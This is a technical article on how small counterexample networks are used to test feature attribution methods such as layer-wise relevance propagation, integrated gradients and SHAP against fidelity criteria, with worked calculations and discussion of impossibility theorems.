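# Counterexample Proofs Against Attribution Methods, and What Simplified Cases Show

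## Attribution scores, relevance propagation and fidelity

An attribution method scores how much each input of a model contributed to one of its outputs. The model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels and the output might be the score for "cat". In a language model, the inputs are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and the output is the score for one candidate next token. Developers use attribution scores to check whether a classifier responds to the animal in an image or to the grass behind it. US law requires a creditor who refuses a consumer loan to state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating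 Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks those reasons by attribution score.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. The network is a function $F$ of $n$ numbers. An attribution of the output $F(x)$ is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$ relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline, such as an all-black image, represents the absence of information. Some methods take no explicit baseline, but all return one number per input.

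### Why there is no ground truth

Nobody has a list of correct scores for a trained network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that people cannot supply one by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need it. People can judge plausibility, meaning how convincing the scores look. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when their method gave high scores to pixels on the leaf in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly. The network may rely on the leaf, or the method may be wrong. They report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a fault in the model from a fault in the method.

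Artificial data lets the designer decide which features matter, but a network trained on it may not use all of them. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Attribution scores that ignored the centre would therefore have described the network correctly, but they would not have matched the features the designer chose.

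Zhang and colleagues set their network weights by hand, so they know which pixels matter to the output. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it finds the dominant colour in an image by detecting certain colours and counting their pixels. Most researchers who want this certainty about which pixels matter use much smaller networks, with a few neurons that a reader can work through on paper. The drawback of both approaches is that training did not produce the network and might never produce one like it.

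### Relevance propagation on one neuron

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that distribute a network's output score backward through its layers, one at a time. The share that a neuron or input receives is its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

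Take a single neuron with inputs 2 and 1, both weights 1, and a constant term of 1. The inputs contribute $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, and with the constant the sum is $z = 4$. The neuron then applies a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 4. That 4 is the relevance $R$ to be shared. LRP passes it through the ReLU unchanged and divides it among the terms of the sum by the epsilon rule:

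$$R_i = \frac{z_i}{z + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z)}\; R, \qquad z = \sum_i z_i + b$$

Here $b$ is the constant term and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero when contributions cancel. With $\varepsilon$ small enough to ignore, the first input gets $\tfrac{2}{4} \times 4 = 2$ and the second gets $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 = 1$. In a larger network, a neuron usually feeds several neurons in the next layer. Its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives back from them, and the rule divides that sum among its own inputs. Attention layers, which multiply activations by one another, need further rules.

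The two inputs now hold 3 of the 4 units of relevance. This falls short of conservation, the founding requirement of LRP that total relevance stay the same from layer to layer, so that the input scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues give the amount that survives one step (with $\varepsilon$ at zero) as $R\,(1 - b/z)$, here $4 \times (1 - \tfrac14) = 3$, and describe the rest as absorbed by the constant. A negative constant adds relevance instead. The stabiliser also absorbs some relevance, and a large one absorbs nearly all of it. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the inputs of this neuron would get about 0.08 and 0.04.

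*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) treats the constant as one more neuron with its own share, so all the shares together still add up to 4. To make the inputs' shares alone add up to 4, one can either leave the constant out of the denominator, which gives shares of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4 \approx 2.67$ and $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 \approx 1.33$, or split the constant's unit equally between the inputs.

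| Bias convention | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant absorbs relevance | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Constant left out of the denominator | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Constant's share split equally | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

None of these is the one correct choice, and Achtibat and colleagues describe problems with the last two. Leaving out the constant can flip the sign of a score. Suppose a neuron has one input contributing −1 and a constant of 3, so its output is 2. The input lowers the output, yet its share is $\tfrac{-1}{-1} \times 2 = +2$. Equal splitting can assign relevance to an input whose value is zero. If that input is itself a neuron in a lower layer, the next step divides by its zero output plus a tiny $\varepsilon$, and the scores become extremely large.

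Published work mixes these conventions. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues, all co-authors of the original LRP paper, write the epsilon rule without the constant in its denominator. This version gives 2.67 and 1.33, where the original formula gives 2 and 1. Software packages also differ. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) tests a variant of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately, on a neuron with input 1, weight 1 and constant −0.25. When only the positive contributions counted, innsight returned 0.75 and innvestigate returned 1, probably because innvestigate included the negative constant among the positive terms. Anyone who publishes a hand calculation about LRP therefore has to say how it treats the constant, or readers may fail to reproduce the numbers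 for reasons unrelated to the argument.

### Gradients, paths and removals

Three other ways of scoring inputs come up constantly, as rivals to LRP or as the yardstick for it.

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the derivative by the input turns a rate into an amount. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with two investments, one of $100,000 that grows by a factor of 1.05 and one of $1,000 that grows by a factor of 10. The second has the larger derivative, so the next dollar should go there, but the first supplied $105,000 of the $115,000 total.

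Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients assigns scores that always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the network's output at the input $x$ and at a baseline $x'$. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" motivates the method with the one-input network $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient times input gives a score of 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline $x' = 0$. Integrated gradients gives a score of 1, which matches the change in output.

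Leave-one-out skips derivatives. It removes one input, usually by setting it to zero or masking it, and records the change:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ without } x_i)$$

On the neuron with inputs 2 and 1, all three methods return 2 and 1 (with zero as the baseline), the same as the epsilon rule when the constant absorbs relevance. Ancona and colleagues prove that these methods give the same result on linear models, and that the epsilon rule equals gradient times input on any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Their proof assumes that the constant absorbs relevance. Under the other conventions, the equality fails even on this one neuron, so a proof against LRP that relies on the equality applies only to the absorbing version.

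When inputs interact, the methods give different attributions. Consider $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both assign the whole output of 1 to the first input. Leave-one-out assigns 1 to each input, since removing either one brings the minimum to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare their method, integrated gradients, with one from economics that assigns ½ to each input, and they concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace such disagreements to choices within each method, including how it defines a feature's absence and what quantity it conserves. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

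The perturbation test has a different job. It grades scores that some other method has produced. Samek and colleagues remove parts of the input in order of their scores, highest first, and record how fast the output falls. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals out of $L$, the result for one input is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( F(x^{(0)}) - F(x^{(k)}) \Big)$$

where AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger value means a better ordering. In their experiments they overwrote 9-by-9-pixel patches with random values, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and LRP scored higher than two older kinds of heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may drop merely because a scrambled image looks like nothing the network met in training. The formula has a second limitation, which the small neuron makes plain. Removing the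 larger input first takes the output from 4 to 2 to 1, for an AOPC of about 1.67, and the opposite order gives 1.33. Scores of 2 and 1 produce the same order as scores of 2.67 and 1.33, so this test cannot help anyone choose between the bias conventions here.

### Fidelity and the need for a criterion

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well the scores reflect what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process and observe that the field has no consistent formal definition. In practice, each author chooses a precise condition, called a fidelity criterion, and tests whether the scores meet it. Examples include agreement with leave-one-out and a high AOPC.

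The choice of criterion can determine which attribution scores are judged best. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on/off features that outputs 20 when all four are on. Switching off each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They then compare three candidate lists of scores by three published criteria. Here the first criterion amounts to the average squared distance between the scores and these leave-one-out values. The other two depend only on the two highest-scoring features.

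| Scores | Squared distance from leave-one-out (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two are gone (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each list comes out ahead in one comparison. The model in this example is fully known and the measurements are sound, so more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that fidelity is an incompletely specified requirement. To meet it, an explanation must make a true claim about the model, but a list of numbers alone does not determine which claim is being made. The purpose of the explanation has to determine that.

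Some recent definitions of fidelity include the missing pieces. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines fidelity relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for them. The second condition addresses the complaint about scrambled images, but it is hard to apply to toy settings, because a network with hand-set weights has had no training.

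Attribution scores cannot always meet the requirement that the scores for any group of inputs add up to the change in output when that group is removed. If a model outputs the minimum of two inputs, 1 and 3, setting either or both to zero lowers the output by 1. The two scores would each have to equal 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study meet this requirement for groups of every size only where the model behaves linearly.

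Sundararajan and colleagues propose the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores. They argue that training can reach either of two sets of weights depending on its random starting point, which should not affect the explanation. They also show that LRP violates the axiom. Whether this makes LRP unfaithful depends on what the scores are supposed to describe. The violation is a defect if they describe the function, but if they describe the internal route from input to output, two networks that take different routes might deserve different scores.

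### The form of the proofs

A counterexample proof against an attribution method needs a small network with every weight stated, an input, the scores the method assigns (with its conventions spelled out), a criterion, and a calculation showing that the scores violate it. Proofs about implementation invariance use a pair of networks. Zhang and colleagues set out the logic of these proofs. The claim being tested is that the method's fidelity reaches some threshold on every model in a class, so one model in the class that falls below the threshold refutes it. Passing on one model is not enough to prove the claim.

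Jacovi and Goldberg noted in 2020 that such proofs had become a trend, which they considered unproductive. An explanation is an approximation, so every method will depart from the model on some inputs, and someone who looks will find them. This is a fair complaint about proofs that show only that a method is "not always faithful", but it has less force against a proof that identifies which rule fails and why.

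In the paper that introduced LRP, Bach and colleagues gave a proof of the second sort, showing that their own conservation requirement does not by itself guarantee meaningful scores. Their example is a linear model with no constant and two inputs that contribute 3 and −1, so the output is 2. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so conservation holds exactly. But Bach and colleagues also want a positive score to mean evidence for the output, and the second input gets a positive score even though removing it would raise the output from 2 to 3. The epsilon rule avoids this problem, giving scores of 3 and −1 on the same model.

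## Stating the claim that a counterexample is meant to refute

A counterexample refutes a claim about all cases. Let $\theta$ stand for a network's weights, $x$ for an input, and $C(\theta, x)$ for the statement that a method's scores meet the chosen criterion on that network and input. The claim has the form

$$\text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x,\ C(\theta, x) \text{ holds,}$$

so a single pair $(\theta, x)$ on which $C$ fails proves it false. Further examples, or bigger ones, do not make it any more false.

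Many criticisms of a method concern how often or how badly it fails, rather than whether it ever fails. "The method usually meets $C$" is a claim about a proportion. One failure is compatible with a failure rate of one in a billion, so refuting the claim requires saying which networks and inputs count and how often each turns up. "The method has low fidelity" is a claim about degree, so it needs a scale. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) contains a lemma that existing LRP rules "achieve low faithfulness" on certain Transformers (the architecture behind most language models), but the argument for it is an example in a simplified setting, with weights set to zero. Such an example can prove that the rules are not always faithful, but other evidence is needed to show that their faithfulness is low.

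Claims that one method is worse than another are just as easy to overstate. The table below uses agreement with leave-one-out as the criterion, zero as the baseline, and the version of the epsilon rule in which the constant absorbs relevance.

| Network and input | Leave-one-out | Epsilon rule | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 2)$ | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

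Each row refutes a universal claim about one method, but neither is evidence about which method does better on trained networks. The top row alone would seem to show that integrated gradients is the better method, and the bottom row alone would suggest the opposite.

### A ladder of claims

Intermediate claims between "it fails here" and "nothing can work" each need their own kind of proof. In the table, a set is open if, for each of its members, it also contains everything sufficiently close to that member.

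| Claim | What the proof needs |
|---|---|
| The method breaks $C$ in one case | One network, one input and one calculation |
| The method breaks $C$ on an open set of cases | Inequalities under which the failure persists, or a continuity argument |
| The method breaks $C$ on every model in a class | A calculation in letters that uses only what defines the class |
| Every method in a class breaks $C$ | A contradiction from the properties that define the class, without any particular method's formula |

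For a neuron with a contribution of −1 and a constant of 3, leaving the constant out of the denominator flips the sign of the score. One more line of algebra shows that this isn't special to those values. Let $c$ be the contribution and $b$ the constant. When the constant and the output are both positive, the score is $c + b$ and the leave-one-out value is $c$. Their signs conflict whenever $c < 0$ and $b > -c$, which defines an open, unbounded set.

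A claim about every model in a class can be equally short. For example, when the constant absorbs relevance, the inputs lose $R\,b/z$, so conservation among the inputs fails on every neuron whose constant and relevance are both nonzero.

Claims about every attribution method often rest on one very simple model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) uses a constant function to show that two popular requirements conflict. Suppose a model outputs 5 whatever its inputs are. If an input that never affects the output must score zero, all the scores are zero. But if the scores must also add up to the output, with no baseline subtracted, they have to add up to 5. No method can meet both requirements on this model, and each of LRP's conventions for handling bias gives up one of them. If the constant absorbs the relevance, the inputs score zero and their scores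 don't add up to the output. Splitting the relevance equally among the inputs preserves the total but gives nonzero scores to inputs that have no effect.

So "every method" and "every model" are separate ranges, and a theorem has to state both. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) covers every model and every explanation, and lets only the place of failure vary. It treats an explanation as a simple function, such as a straight line, fitted to the model around one input. However well the explanation fits there, the theorem guarantees another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least $d$, the smallest worst-case error that any function of the simple kind could achieve over the whole input range. Consider the peaked function

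$$P(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1),$$

which climbs from 0 to 3 at $x = 1$ and then falls, reaching 2 at $x = 2$. The line $4 - x$ fits it perfectly between 1 and 2 and is off by 4 at zero. The best single line for the whole stretch from 0 to 2 is $x + 1$, which is off by 1 at worst, so the theorem promises an error of at least 1 somewhere. If the model is itself a straight line, $d$ is zero and the theorem promises nothing.

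A good theorem of this kind states the cases where it does not apply. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, for piecewise-linear models in general, no map of scores can satisfy two conditions at once: that the map and the input together determine the output, and that the scores depend on the input only through the linear piece on which it lies. The constants cause the conflict, because a piece with $D$ inputs has $D$ slopes and one constant, but the map has only $D$ numbers. The proof then lists the exceptions, which are networks without constants and models that are linear throughout.

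### Embedding a small network in a large one

A toy counterexample refutes a universal claim despite the common objection that real networks have billions of weights, because a large network can contain the small one. One can build it by adding neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and layers that copy their inputs (a ReLU copies any non-negative number exactly). The large network computes the same function as the small one, and its output does not depend on the extra inputs. The epsilon rule assigns zero relevance to a neuron that contributes nothing and passes relevance through a copying layer unchanged, so the scores stay the same and the method still violates the criterion.

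The argument holds only under two conditions. One is that the scoring rule ignores the padding, which equal splitting does not do. For the neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and a constant of 1, equal splitting gave scores of 2.5 and 1.5. Adding eight inputs that contribute zero splits the constant among ten inputs instead of two, so the original scores fall to 2.1 and 1.1 and the added inputs receive a total of 0.8.

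Adding silent inputs to the neuron must also not change the criterion's result. On that neuron, the AOPC (the average drop in output over a series of removals) is 1.67 for the better removal order and 1.33 for the worse one. With eight silent inputs added and removed last, the values are 2.64 and 2.55. A criterion that tolerated a shortfall of 0.1 from the best order would reject the worse order on the original neuron but accept it on the padded one.

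A method's defender can also fairly respond to embedding by claiming fidelity only for networks that training produces. Training is unlikely to produce a huge network with almost all its weights at zero.

### When a failure survives small changes

A continuity argument can show that a failure does not depend on exact numbers. Let $m(\theta, x)$ be the margin by which the scores break the criterion, positive when they break it. If $m$ is positive and continuous at the toy case, it stays positive for all weights and inputs close enough to that case. The failure then occupies a region with nonzero volume, and randomly drawn weights could land in it. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) uses the same kind of argument on a different problem. It constructs one setting of the weights with the desired property, shows that nearby settings share it, and concludes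 that a set of positive volume has it. This argument does not show how large the region is, which requires inequalities like those for $c$ and $b$ above.

The continuity must be in the model's weights. Taimeskhanov and Garreau define a stricter kind, in which two models' scores must be close whenever their outputs are close everywhere. Gradient times input fails this test. Adding a sawtooth of height 0.01 and slope ±1 to a model hardly changes its output, but changes the score at $x = 2$ by 2. But the sawtooth requires some weights that are far from zero, so this example does not refute an argument about small changes to the weights.

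Several common features of toy networks do spoil it. The worst is an exact zero in a denominator. Return to the neuron with contribution $c$ and constant 3, with the constant left out of the denominator. With the stabiliser $\varepsilon$ included, the input's score is

$$\frac{|c|}{|c| + \varepsilon}\,(c + 3).$$

At $c = 0$ the score is 0, but with $\varepsilon$ at one millionth, a contribution of 0.001 already scores about 3. Without the stabiliser, the formula at $c = 0$ is 0/0, which is undefined. The stabilised score is continuous, so the theorem about nearby weights applies, but "nearby" means within roughly a millionth. We can therefore infer almost nothing about an input with a small weight from a proof that this input scores zero because its weight is zero.

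Ties cause a similar problem. Suppose a criterion requires input 1 to rank above input 2, and a method scores both at exactly 2. A slight change to the weights may put either input ahead, so some neighbouring networks satisfy the criterion. ReLU corners are a third source of the problem. On the peaked function $P$, gradient times input is close to 3 just below $x = 1$ and close to −1 just above it, so an example placed exactly at the peak doesn't show how the method behaves on either side.

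The two arguments can be combined, by embedding the toy network in a large one and then making the zero weights slightly nonzero, only if the scores are continuous at those zeros. This depends heavily on the bias convention. Suppose we add one neuron to a network whose output neuron has no bias. The new neuron's two inputs contribute 0.01 and −0.009999, its bias is 0.01, and its outgoing weight is 0.01, so it adds about 0.0001 to the output. If the bias absorbs relevance, the neuron passes back about 0.0001 and −0.0001. If LRP leaves the bias out of the denominator, the two contributions nearly cancel there, and without a stabiliser the neuron passes back about 1 and −1. Scores that large could hide a violation in the original network or create one that was not there.

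The pairs of networks in proofs about implementation invariance need separate treatment because, after a change to one weight in either network, the two generally no longer compute the same function and the comparison no longer applies. Among all pairs of networks, the pairs with identical functions form a subset with no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper, so it contains no open set of pairs.

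The remedy is to change both networks together. One can define the second network by applying a fixed recipe to the first, one that preserves the function whatever the weights are, and then vary the first network's weights. If the difference between the two sets of scores is continuous in those weights, it remains after small changes. Grigsby and colleagues list recipes that work on every fully connected ReLU network. One can reorder the neurons in a layer, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Some networks also have neurons that never activate, even after slight changes to their weights, so those weights can vary without changing the function. Their experiments suggest that this extra freedom becomes more likely as randomly initialised networks get deeper, and less likely as width and input dimension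 grow together, so equivalent networks are not limited to tiny examples.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved the best-known result about a whole class of methods. It applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if, for every choice of baseline distribution, its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over that distribution. It is linear if it treats a sum of functions term by term. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features. The result also requires a class of models rich enough to contain functions that behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere. Piecewise-linear functions suffice, so ReLU networks meet this condition.

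Two single-input models illustrate the argument. One is the straight line $A(x) = x$ and the other is the peaked function $P$. Both output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 2 at the input $x = 2$, so completeness requires a score of 2 for both. But raising the input slightly from 2 raises the output of $A$ and lowers the output of $P$. A user who sees the score and answers "the output will rise" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ on $A$ and $1 - p$ on $P$. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user answered by tossing a coin.

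Taimeskhanov and Garreau show why more inputs do not help. If a model uses only feature $j$, then a method that is complete and gives irrelevant features zero must give feature $j$ the whole difference $f(x_j) - f(x'_j)$, whatever the slope at $x_j$.

Theorems 3.3 and 3.4 of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* turn this into a limit on any test that uses the scores to settle a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the input. Sensitivity is the test's chance of returning yes when the correct answer is yes, and specificity is its chance of returning no when the correct answer is no, each measured on the model in the class where that chance is lowest. Sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1, which random guessing already achieves. Because both are worst-case measures, the theorems leave open how well the scores work on average.

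Bilodeau and colleagues remark that a single counterexample is enough to prove such a result, although uncountably many exist. Their being uncountable doesn't show that they are common, since a line also contains uncountably many points but has no area. For example, moving the peak of $P$ to any point between 0 and 2 and adjusting the slopes to match gives uncountably many functions that training may never produce.

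Experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks show the failure, since this doesn't follow from the theorem alone. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once the user has specified a concrete question, simply evaluating the model many times can answer it better than more complex attribution methods.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) overstates the theorem by summarising it as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". Integrated gradients has both properties, and the theorem would apply to nothing if no method did. The same paper contains 305 theorems and lemmas checked in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, but Lean does not check the sentences that describe other people's results.

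How much such a theorem counts against a method in practice depends on the class of models it covers. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could still be the model. They prove that gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, but informative when its slopes and curvature are known to be small. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. If a developer can guarantee that a model meets such a restriction, the general result no longer counts against the method, and a critic must find a counterexample within the restricted class.

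### Whether the theorem covers LRP

Bilodeau and colleagues do not mention LRP, and their assumptions exclude it for two reasons. First, the methods they consider take a function as input, whereas LRP takes a network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that the epsilon rule can assign different relevance for identical outputs, depending on how the network factors the computation. Second, their notion of completeness requires attributions to sum to a total that changes with the baseline. LRP has no baseline, so its total cannot match for every choice of baseline.

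LRP does depend only on the function in one case. On a ReLU network, with the constant absorbing relevance, the epsilon rule equals gradient times input. This version is not complete, and the pair $A$ and $P$ is not a counterexample to it. At $x = 2$, the two hidden neurons of $P$ contribute 6 and −4 to the output. The first passes its 6 to the input. The second has a constant of −1, so its share increases in magnitude from −4 to −8. The input's score is therefore −2 on $P$, which has the correct sign for a falling function, and 2 on $A$.

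If the constant is left out of the denominator, the second neuron passes back −4. The score is then 2 on both models, so the user cannot use it to tell them apart. Every version of LRP that conserves relevance has this problem on a one-input network, because all the relevance must end up on the only input. So the theorem does not apply to LRP, but its central example is a direct counterexample to the conserving versions. An argument against these versions should write out that calculation instead of citing the theorem.

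The theorem still does not apply if we remove all constants from the network. The epsilon rule then conserves relevance exactly, and the relevances sum to the total that completeness requires for a baseline of zero. But a ReLU network with one input and no constants is linear on each side of zero, so it cannot compute $P$, and the model class is no longer rich enough for the theorem.

### Recourse against robustness

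Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a theorem that does cover LRP. Recourse means advice on how to change a decision, such as what a rejected loan applicant could do differently. A method is recourse sensitive if, wherever a change of size at most $\delta$ would benefit the user enough, its scores point towards such a change. It is robust if its scores vary continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice. Under mild conditions on what counts as a benefit, there is a continuous model on which no method has both properties.

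A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the model be $f(x) = x^2$, and suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move $x$ by at most 2. Moving left works when $x \le 0.75$, and moving right works when $x \ge -0.75$. The score must therefore be negative below −0.75, where only a move left works, and positive above 0.75, where only a move right works. A continuous score has to equal zero somewhere in between, and there it gives the user no direction even though moving either way would work.

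Fokkema and colleagues handle models with many inputs by embedding a one-dimensional function along a line segment in the larger input space and keeping the model's output constant in every other direction.

Every attribution method therefore has a counterexample to at least one of the two properties. The theorem does not determine which one, so Fokkema and colleagues work that out method by method. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is always continuous and so must fail at recourse. On $x^2$ its score is $2x$, which fails only at zero, where it vanishes. Integrated gradients fails more widely. On $e^{-x^2}$, with a baseline of zero, its score is negative at every point except zero. A user at $x > \delta$ who wants to lower the output has to move right, but the score points left, so the method fails on an open set.

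Counterfactual explanations, which point to the nearest input with the desired outcome, fail in the opposite way. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, the advice is to move straight outward, and a tiny move across the centre reverses the direction. The centre is a single point, but everyone near it has a close neighbour who gets the opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues therefore warn against dismissing a failure because the set of points where it occurs has no volume.

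In the experiment, a classifier accepts a profile photo if $x^2$ is large enough, where $x$ is the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. For one rejected photo, the gradient methods assigned zero to every pixel, although darkening the background would have led to acceptance.

The conflict disappears when the accepted inputs form a convex region, one with no dents or holes. The nearest accepted point then moves smoothly as the user's input changes, and pointing towards it satisfies both requirements. Linear classifiers are the simplest case. A method can also avoid the conflict by returning all the useful directions at once instead of a single list of scores.

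The theorem covers LRP because the theorem concerns one fixed model and allows any rule for assigning scores to its inputs. A ReLU network can compute the model in the full proof exactly. With $\delta = 1$ and a user who wants a positive output, the model can be −1 for $|x|$ up to 0.75, rise steeply to 1 at $|x| = 0.875$, and stay there. When the constant absorbs relevance, the epsilon rule gives a score of zero along the flat stretch in the middle, even though a user at 0.5 could have reached a positive output by moving to 1. At $x = 0.75$ the score jumps from 0 to 12. This version of LRP therefore breaks both requirements on the same network. That matters much more to a rejected applicant looking for advice than to a developer who wants to know which inputs produced the output.

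## Choosing a fidelity criterion for the example

A single small model can be a counterexample to LRP or a case where LRP works perfectly, depending on the fidelity criterion. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, construct such a model from a signal $y$ and some noise $n$. The first input contains both, and the second contains only the noise:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

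A linear regression trained to recover $y$ learns the weights 1 and −1, because $x_1 - x_2 = y$. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. The model has no bias term, so every convention for handling bias gives the same scores. Under the epsilon rule, these are 3 and −2.

Leave-one-out gives the same two scores as LRP, 3 and −2. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 1 to −2, and setting the second to zero raises it from 1 to 3. The scores are correct by that criterion, but Kindermans and colleagues consider them wrong. In their view, a correct attribution multiplies each weight by only the part of the input that carries the signal, which gives 1 and 0. LRP multiplies the weights by the whole input, so the noise adds 2 to the first score and −2 to the second. These amounts cancel when the scores are summed to give the output, but they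 still distort the individual scores by this standard. Whether the −2 is an error therefore depends on whether attribution should show where the signal is or what the model uses.

Kindermans and colleagues also propose grading any estimate of the signal by subtracting it from the input and checking whether the remainder still correlates with $y$. If we assume that the signal lies along the weight vector, the estimate is (0.5, −0.5) and the remainder is $n + y/2$ in both positions. This remainder still correlates with $y$, so the estimate fails. The estimate (1, 0) leaves only noise and passes. But LRP in effect treats the whole input as signal, which leaves a remainder of zero. Zero has no covariance with anything, so LRP trivially meets their condition for an optimal estimate. The case against LRP here therefore depends on their definition of the signal, which excludes the noise, rather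 than on the grading formula.

The signal criterion also requires more than a network and an input. Suppose $x_1$ is a shop's income, $x_2$ is its costs, the two vary independently, and the target is profit. The same weights of 1 and −1 are still correct, but now because the second input does carry information about the target. A method that receives only the network and the input (3, 2) must return the same scores in both situations, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The example therefore refutes all such methods, including leave-one-out, integrated gradients and every version of LRP, and an author who blames LRP's sharing rules has misidentified the cause.

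There is some evidence that the example resembles trained networks. Kindermans and colleagues examined the neurons of VGG16, a trained image classifier, and found that a direction learned from data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's weight vector did. They infer that the weights in VGG16, like those in the example, largely serve to cancel noise.

### Suppressor variables

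Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the target, but it improves prediction by removing noise from another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A physiological marker reveals a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a large score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

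Their experiment used linear classifiers trained on 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern appeared in the upper left and upper right. LRP gave substantial scores to the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class. It gave much lower scores to the lower left corner, which contained the signal without the distracting pattern. So LRP also fails this criterion with learned weights, at least in linear models.

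Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, formalize the complaint as a criterion called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a feature a nonzero score only when that feature is statistically associated with the target. They argue that a method needs this property whenever people use its scores to diagnose a model, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions.

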